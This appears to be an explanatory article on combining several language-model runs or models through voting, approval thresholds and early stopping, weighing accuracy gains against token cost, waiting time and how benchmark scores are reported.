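The practical gain from a panel was modest. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the average error by 6.6% compared with five runs of each member. The mixture also beat five runs of its best member, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of 4,928 mixtures drawn from all 15 models, none significantly beat five runs of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the proportions could differ for large reasoning models.

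### Panels on law and prediction markets

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong option, it overstates how much the models agree, because a question that only one model misses counts as 100%.

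The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail on the same items. But the models' accuracies also varied widely, from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote beat their average by almost ten points and outscored 11 of the 15 models. Each model answered only once, at temperature 0, so the experiment can't show whether 15 runs of Gemini would have done better than the panel.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers present as knowledge lost in the vote. However, at least one of 15 random guesses among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. Choosing a different panel would not fix some of the shared failures, because two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution whose text the models had not received.

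*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions about whether events that people had bet on had happened. The models used the same search results for each question. Their accuracies were between 81.2% and 82.4%, and their vote reached 82.9%, six more right answers than the best model. Differences in accuracy this small can't explain why voting helped so little. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time, although that calculation treats all questions as equally hard. The actual errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

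All three models agreed on the wrong answer in about 114 of the vote's 203 errors, so no way of weighting their votes could have corrected those. In one case, the question was whether Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten sources mentioned Powell as a host, and all three models wrongly answered no. Running a separate search for each model might have helped more than adding a fourth model.

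Agreement was still informative. Unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time and split decisions 57.8%.

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, and accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to persuasive wrong arguments, but most of it probably has another cause. The models revised only 88 answers, with a net loss of two right ones. When they agreed before any discussion, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the first test.

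### How many approvals to require

A panel can accept a case when at least $k$ of its $n$ members approve it, and $k$ doesn't have to be a majority. Li and Hai (2026) studied such rules in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 28 models that judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions.

Li and Hai treat each vote as a hidden score that falls above or below a cut-off, and estimate how strongly the scores of two voters correlate across cases. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model (the mean was 0.84), and a vote of three such runs barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. Open models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. If all members have accuracy $p$ above one half and correlation $\rho$, even an infinitely large majority has an error rate of

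$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, unlimited members reduce the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

The best $k$ depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $A_G$ and $A_B$ be the chances that the panel accepts a good case and a bad one. The expected loss is

$$(1 - A_G) + \kappa A_B$$

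where $\kappa$ is the ratio of bad cases to good ones, multiplied by the cost of accepting a bad case relative to rejecting a good one. Suppose that good and bad code changes are equally common, and that accepting a bad one costs four times as much, so $\kappa = 4$. Five independent models each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones. Requiring three approvals gives a loss of 0.47, while requiring four reduces it to 0.33.

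In tests on new cases from the same four tasks, the majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 (on a scale multiplied by 100). Choosing $k$ according to costs, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. The first change accounted for 82% of the total improvement. A project can get most of the benefit without estimating correlations, but it still needs graded cases to learn how often each model approves good and bad changes.

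### When consensus selects the wrong code

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small models write ten programs each per problem. Each of several methods then picked ten of the 100 programs to test, and a problem counted as solved if any of those ten passed. The similarity scores in the table come from CodeBERTScore, which compares the meaning of two pieces of code.

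| Ten programs tested | Defects4J (525 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (164 bugs) | LiveCodeBench (454 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the best single model | 112 | 122 | 155 |
| One from each model | 97 | 123 | 169 |
| Those most similar to the rest | 22 | 69 | 104 |
| Those chosen to differ from one another | 157 | 130 | 162 |
| Perfect selection | 205 | 141 | 185 |

Choosing by consensus did much worse than taking one program from each model. The researchers call this a "popularity trap", in which models often write similar programs that fail in the same way. The comparison exaggerates the problem for a method that returns one answer, because ten near-copies are little more likely to include a working program than a single program is to work. The first two rows compare a panel with its best member when both have the same number of programs tested, and the panel clearly won only on LiveCodeBench.

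### Which tasks suit a panel

The largest gain for a panel was in Liu's votes on AIME 2024, a mathematics test where wrong answers can differ from one another, unlike those in Kota's two-option test. But Liu found little gain on AIME 2025, which has the same format, and both AIME tests are small. The two-point lead Chen found on MATH-500 is therefore probably a better estimate of how much equally strong models add in mathematics.

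Different models can choose the same wrong answer even when a question has many options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did so on six others.

Removing the answer options can also reveal failures that guessing had hidden. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions from GPQA Diamond with and without options. With options, the models almost never all missed the same question, but without them, they all missed the same 10. Code reviews have no options either, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how often at least one member of a panel would find a defect.

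Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how accurate a panel's majority vote will be. Suppose three models are each right half the time, and any two of them err independently. If all three fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly one fails on each of the others, the vote is right 75% of the time. But if all three succeed on a quarter and exactly two fail on each of the others, the vote is right only 25% of the time. A project therefore has to test the whole panel on graded cases and compare it with the same number of runs of its best model.

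## Cost, delay and use in products

Five runs of a model produce about five times as much text as one, and a user charged by the token pays for all of it. The runs can take place at the same time, so the wait need not be five times as long.

### The price of five reviews

Suppose each run reads $I$ tokens and writes $O$ tokens, including any reasoning, and the last $R$ of these are the report. An aggregator then reads the original input and all $n$ reports, and writes $A$ tokens. With prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, the total cost is

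$$C = n\,(I\,p_{\text{in}} + O\,p_{\text{out}}) + (I + nR)\,p_{\text{in}} + A\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The last two terms disappear if a program counts votes instead.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a code change and the files around it take up 50,000 tokens, and each run writes 5,000 tokens, 1,000 of which are the review. One review then costs $0.30. The table shows the cost of five reviews merged by an aggregator that also writes 5,000 tokens.

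| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the five runs | $1.00 | $0.29 |
| Output of the five runs | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Aggregator reads the code again | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Aggregator reads the five reviews | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Aggregator's output | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $1.82 | $0.92 |

With caching, the provider stores the processed input so that later requests can reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, for Opus 5.5, a twentieth of that price for each reuse. This cuts the cost of the merged report from six times that of a single review to three times.

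A request can reuse the shared text only after an earlier request has stored it, so the project would need to start one run slightly before the other four. The shared text also has to come first and be identical each time, so shuffling the parts of a code change between runs, as Bugbot did, would lose most of the saving.

The aggregator's input costs little in this example, but the cost grows with the number and length of the reports. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Suppose ten runs each read 50,000 tokens and write a 6,000-token report. If the aggregator reads the same 50,000 tokens plus all ten reports, its prompt is 110,000 tokens. That input costs $0.055, more than the input to all ten runs together ($0.05).

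### Waiting time

If the runs happen in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one and then for the aggregator. Suppose run times are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The slowest of five parallel runs takes about 72 seconds on average, whereas five runs in sequence take an average of 300 seconds in total. The aggregator adds to the wait in both cases, because it can't start until it has the reports.

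Users can also choose between lower prices and faster replies. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests, which it does not answer immediately. For some models, it charges double for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

On a user's own machine, extra runs can be almost free. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, explain this with a simple model of the hardware. To write one token, a chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the calculations. Several runs can share each reading. The time per step therefore stays constant until the number of runs reaches

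$$B^* = \frac{b\,F}{2\beta}$$

where $b$ is the number of bytes per weight, $F$ the number of calculations the chip can do per second, and $\beta$ the number of bytes it can read per second. For an Nvidia H100 and 16-bit weights, $B^*$ is about 295.

In practice, delays appear with fewer parallel runs than the theoretical model predicts, because it leaves out other work that grows with each added run. In one test, four parallel runs took 1.35 times as long as one, and eight took 1.73 times. A provider's server has less spare capacity because it is also handling other users' requests.

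### Stopping when the lead is safe

A fixed number of runs wastes money on easy questions. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a rule that checks after each run whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead:

1. Choose an acceptable risk, such as 5%, and a maximum number of runs, such as 40.
2. Draw a run and count the votes for the two most common answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$.
3. Calculate the chance that the answer in second place is really the more common one.
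4. If this chance is below the acceptable risk, return the leading answer. Otherwise draw another run, up to the maximum.

For step 3, the rule ignores all other answers and assumes that, before any votes, every split between the two leaders is equally likely. The chance is then

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,v_1+v_2+1}}\sum_{j=v_1+1}^{v_1+v_2+1}\binom{v_1+v_2+1}{j}$$

| Votes for the leader | Votes for second place | Chance that the order is wrong |
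|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 3.3% |

One rule stops sampling if the first four answers match, but requires seven runs if one answer differs from the rest. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with five models on five sets of mostly mathematical questions. The rule used an average of 7.2 runs instead of 40, with the same accuracy of 84.6%.

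The 5% is not guaranteed for each question. If two answers are almost equally common, the first four runs agree about 12% of the time, and nearly half of those agreements are on the less common answer. A stricter rule called PPR-1v1, which accounts for repeated checking, needs eight matching answers at the same 5% level when only two answers are possible. Neither rule protects against error when the model's most common answer is wrong.

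Checking after every run is also slower, because the runs can't happen in parallel. Drawing a few reports at a time is a compromise. One method draws small groups until all the answers in a group match.

Newer rules use more information than the two vote counts. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) also counts the votes for all other answers combined, and *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the model's probabilities for the possible answers at the end of each run. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more weight to confident runs. With Gemma-3-27B on GSM8K, this method used 41% less computation than counting votes, while accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.5%.

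A customer may not be able to check whether a provider follows the rule. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one look necessary. For example, it could draw several answers in secret and report them in an order that keeps the vote close.

### More runs for harder questions

With many questions and a fixed budget, the runs saved on easy questions can go to hard ones. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* works out how many each question needs. If the two most common answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that a vote of $x$ runs misses the modal answer falls roughly as

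$$e^{-mx}, \qquad m = \left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2$$

By this estimate, a question with a 70% to 20% lead needs about 20 runs for a 95% chance of returning the modal answer. For the startup crash, where the lead was 40% to 35%, the estimate is about 1,800 runs, but the true number is about 800. The estimate is therefore better for comparing questions than for setting an exact number of runs.

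If someone knew $m$ for every question in advance, the best allocation would be

$$x = \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{m}{\lambda}$$

runs for questions with $m$ above a cut-off $\lambda$, which depends on the budget, and none for the rest. Very close questions get nothing because the same runs do more good elsewhere.

Nobody knows $m$ in advance, so the paper also proposes Blend-ASC, which gives each new run to the question whose votes are currently most uncertain. It starts with the simple rule above and gradually shifts to PPR-1v1. No question can receive more than 16 times the average number of runs. *PETS* instead runs every question a few times in a warm-up stage and uses the results to divide the remaining runs among the questions.

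Blend-ASC matched a fixed vote of 64 runs with 6.8 times fewer runs on average at temperature 0.8, and 3.1 times fewer at temperature 1, where answers vary more. The savings also varied by task. On GPQA Diamond, a small Llama model still needed 26 runs at temperature 0.8.

These tests drew the votes from 100 stored runs per question and used only questions whose most common answer was correct. On a normal test set, Blend-ASC would also waste runs on questions whose most common answer is wrong.

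### Two runs that reason in different ways

Saparkhan and colleagues save more by alternating between two ways of reasoning. One run works through the problem in words, and the next writes a program that computes the answer. The software stops when any verbal answer matches any program's answer, when the stopping rule above is satisfied, or after 40 runs.

The first two runs were enough on 78.6% of questions.

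| Method | Average runs | Thousands of tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verbal run | 1 | – | 81.4 |
| Vote of 40 verbal runs | 40 | 81.7 | 84.6 |
| Verbal runs with early stopping | 7.2 | 15.1 | 84.6 |
| Alternating until the two kinds agree | 4.3 | 8.3 | 85.4 |

Verbal solutions and programs tend to make different mistakes. A verbal solution may get a subtraction wrong, while a program may use division where it needs a remainder. Agreement between the two is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two verbal solutions, and stopping when the first two verbal answers matched gave lower accuracy. Running a program took only 0.4 seconds on average.

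The researchers estimate that a match is "safe" more than 99% of the time, meaning that either the answer is correct or the full set of runs would also have given a wrong answer. When both kinds of run agreed on a wrong answer, they had usually misread the question in the same way, for example by treating a yearly pay rise as a one-time rise.

The savings depend on the task and the model. The method needed 8.1 runs on average on the competition problems in MATH, compared with 2.6 on GSM8K. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in both kinds of reasoning, stopping at the first match scored 49.8% on MATH, while a verbal vote scored 51.4%.

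Few code-review findings have a numerical answer that a program could compute. The closest equivalent is to ask one run to explain the bug and another to write a test that triggers it.

### A larger model run once

The money for several runs could instead buy one run of a better model. With the token counts from the earlier example, one review by Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.60 (at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), while five cached and merged reviews by Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.46 (at $2 and $10). Prices alone can't show which report is better, but on SWR-Bench, five merged reviews by a smaller model scored slightly higher than one review by a larger model and cost less.

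Galanti and colleagues made this comparison on a single machine, using programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote eight programs for each task, and software ran them on visible tests. Among the programs that passed, the software picked the one with the highest average log-probability. That program counted as correct if it passed separate hidden tests. The 32B model from the same family made one attempt at each task.

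| Test (tasks) | 32B, one attempt (%) | 7B, eight attempts (%) | Speed of the eight attempts relative to the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (378) | 77.9 | 77.8 | 2.0× |
| HumanEval+ (164) | 85.1 | 89.4 | 2.2× |
| LiveCodeBench (175) | 27.1 | 27.5 | 5.9× |
| BigCodeBench (1,034) | 56.6 | 62.7 | 1.3× |

The smaller model matched the larger one on two tests and beat it on the other two. The difference on LiveCodeBench was less than one problem. The smaller model also used less energy and about a quarter of the memory.

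Part of the gain comes from the visible tests, which the 32B model's single attempt did not use. When a compressed version of the 7B model had to write its own tests, 50 attempts beat the 32B model by less than a point on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, but fell 1.6 points short on HumanEval+ and 3.2 on BigCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, many right and wrong programs gave the same results on the generated tests, so no selector that relied on those results could have told them apart.

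A small model can also be unable to solve a problem at all. The compressed 7B model found no correct program for 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, even with 500 attempts. A 3B model needed 16 attempts to match one attempt by a 14B model on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower and less energy-efficient than the 14B model on two Apple laptop chips.

*Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) compared a 7B model with a 32B model under the same time limit. Repeated sampling from the 7B model did better than the 32B model in all ten groups of Python tasks. In C#, it did slightly better in six groups, the same in two and worse in two. The paper scored outputs by their similarity to a reference program, which is weaker evidence than passing tests.

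These gains in speed and energy apply to a machine with idle capacity, but a customer billed by the token pays for all eight attempts.

### One longer line of reasoning

Instead of sampling five reports, a project could let one run think five times as long. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares a vote of $N$ runs with a single run that has $N$ times the reasoning budget. In its mathematical model, both approaches have an error rate that more computation can't reduce.

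For the single run, this floor is the error rate $\varepsilon_\infty$ that remains however long it reasons. For the vote, it is the share $F$ of cases in which a run is wrong more often than right. The method with the lower floor has the lower error rate once $N$ is large enough, but with only five runs, either method could have the lower error rate.

A project may not know $F$, but it can estimate the error rate $\varepsilon$ of a single run (below one half) and the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two runs. These give an upper limit:

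$$F \le \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + \left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2}$$

In the paper's example, $\varepsilon$ is 5.5% and $\rho$ is 0.12, so $F$ is at most 3.1%. If longer reasoning can't get the error rate below 3.1%, a large enough vote is sure to do better.

The limit is much less useful for harder tasks with stronger correlation. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it allows $F$ to be as high as 47%. Longer reasoning starts from an error rate of 20%, so the limit can't guarantee that a vote would do better than longer reasoning.

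Anchan and Sen treat each run as either right or wrong, so their model also leaves out cases where the right answer wins the vote without a majority because the wrong answers are scattered. Their experiments tested when to divide a task between several agents, not whether a vote beats longer reasoning. In Althoubi's experiment with real models, one run with reasoning beat a vote of eight runs without it and used about half as many tokens.

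*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped improving once they reasoned for longer than they had in training. Tillman thinks laboratories began to overcome this limit only in the past year, and perhaps only for some kinds of task. If so, older comparisons between voting and longer reasoning may understate what one long run can now do.

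### Reading a published score

Companies that sell models usually publish benchmark scores, which are hard to interpret without the number of runs behind them. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists effort levels, but not the number of runs or how Anthropic chose or averaged the answers. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at extra-high effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% at medium effort. Anthropic refers readers to a separate system card for its methods.

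Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, model instances that work under a lead agent. The subagents work in parallel, but this differs from repeated sampling if each one does a different part of the task. A score from such a system doesn't show how much voting or selection contributed.

The results of Galanti and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. On BigCodeBench, the compressed 7B model scored as follows:

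| What the score measures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One run | 46.3 |
| Selected from 50 runs with the model's own tests | 53.5 |
| Selected from 50 runs with the benchmark's visible tests | 67.9 |

The 32B model scored 56.6% with one run. The smaller model would look ten points worse or eleven points better than that, depending on which row a company published. A chart comparing one model's vote of 64 runs with a rival's single run has the same flaw, because the rival might also gain from voting.

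A customer who sends one request should expect the single-run score. Even a customer who pays for 50 runs may not get the higher scores, because the selector may rely on tests that exist only for the benchmark. If a company tried several methods and published the best result, the winner's curse would also inflate the score.

A published score should therefore come with:

- the average accuracy of a single run, and the number of runs behind that average
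- the number of runs used for each returned answer
- how the answer was chosen, and whether the selector had tests or other information that users would lack
- coverage on the same runs
- the model's settings, including effort and any limit on length
- the total tokens, price and waiting time per question, including aggregation
- the same figures for every model in the comparison

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests ten models on 280 chains of coding tasks, with eight attempts per chain. It reports the average success rate over all eight attempts, the result of a single attempt, and coverage on the same eight. Comparing these figures shows how much of a model's success depends on having more than one try.
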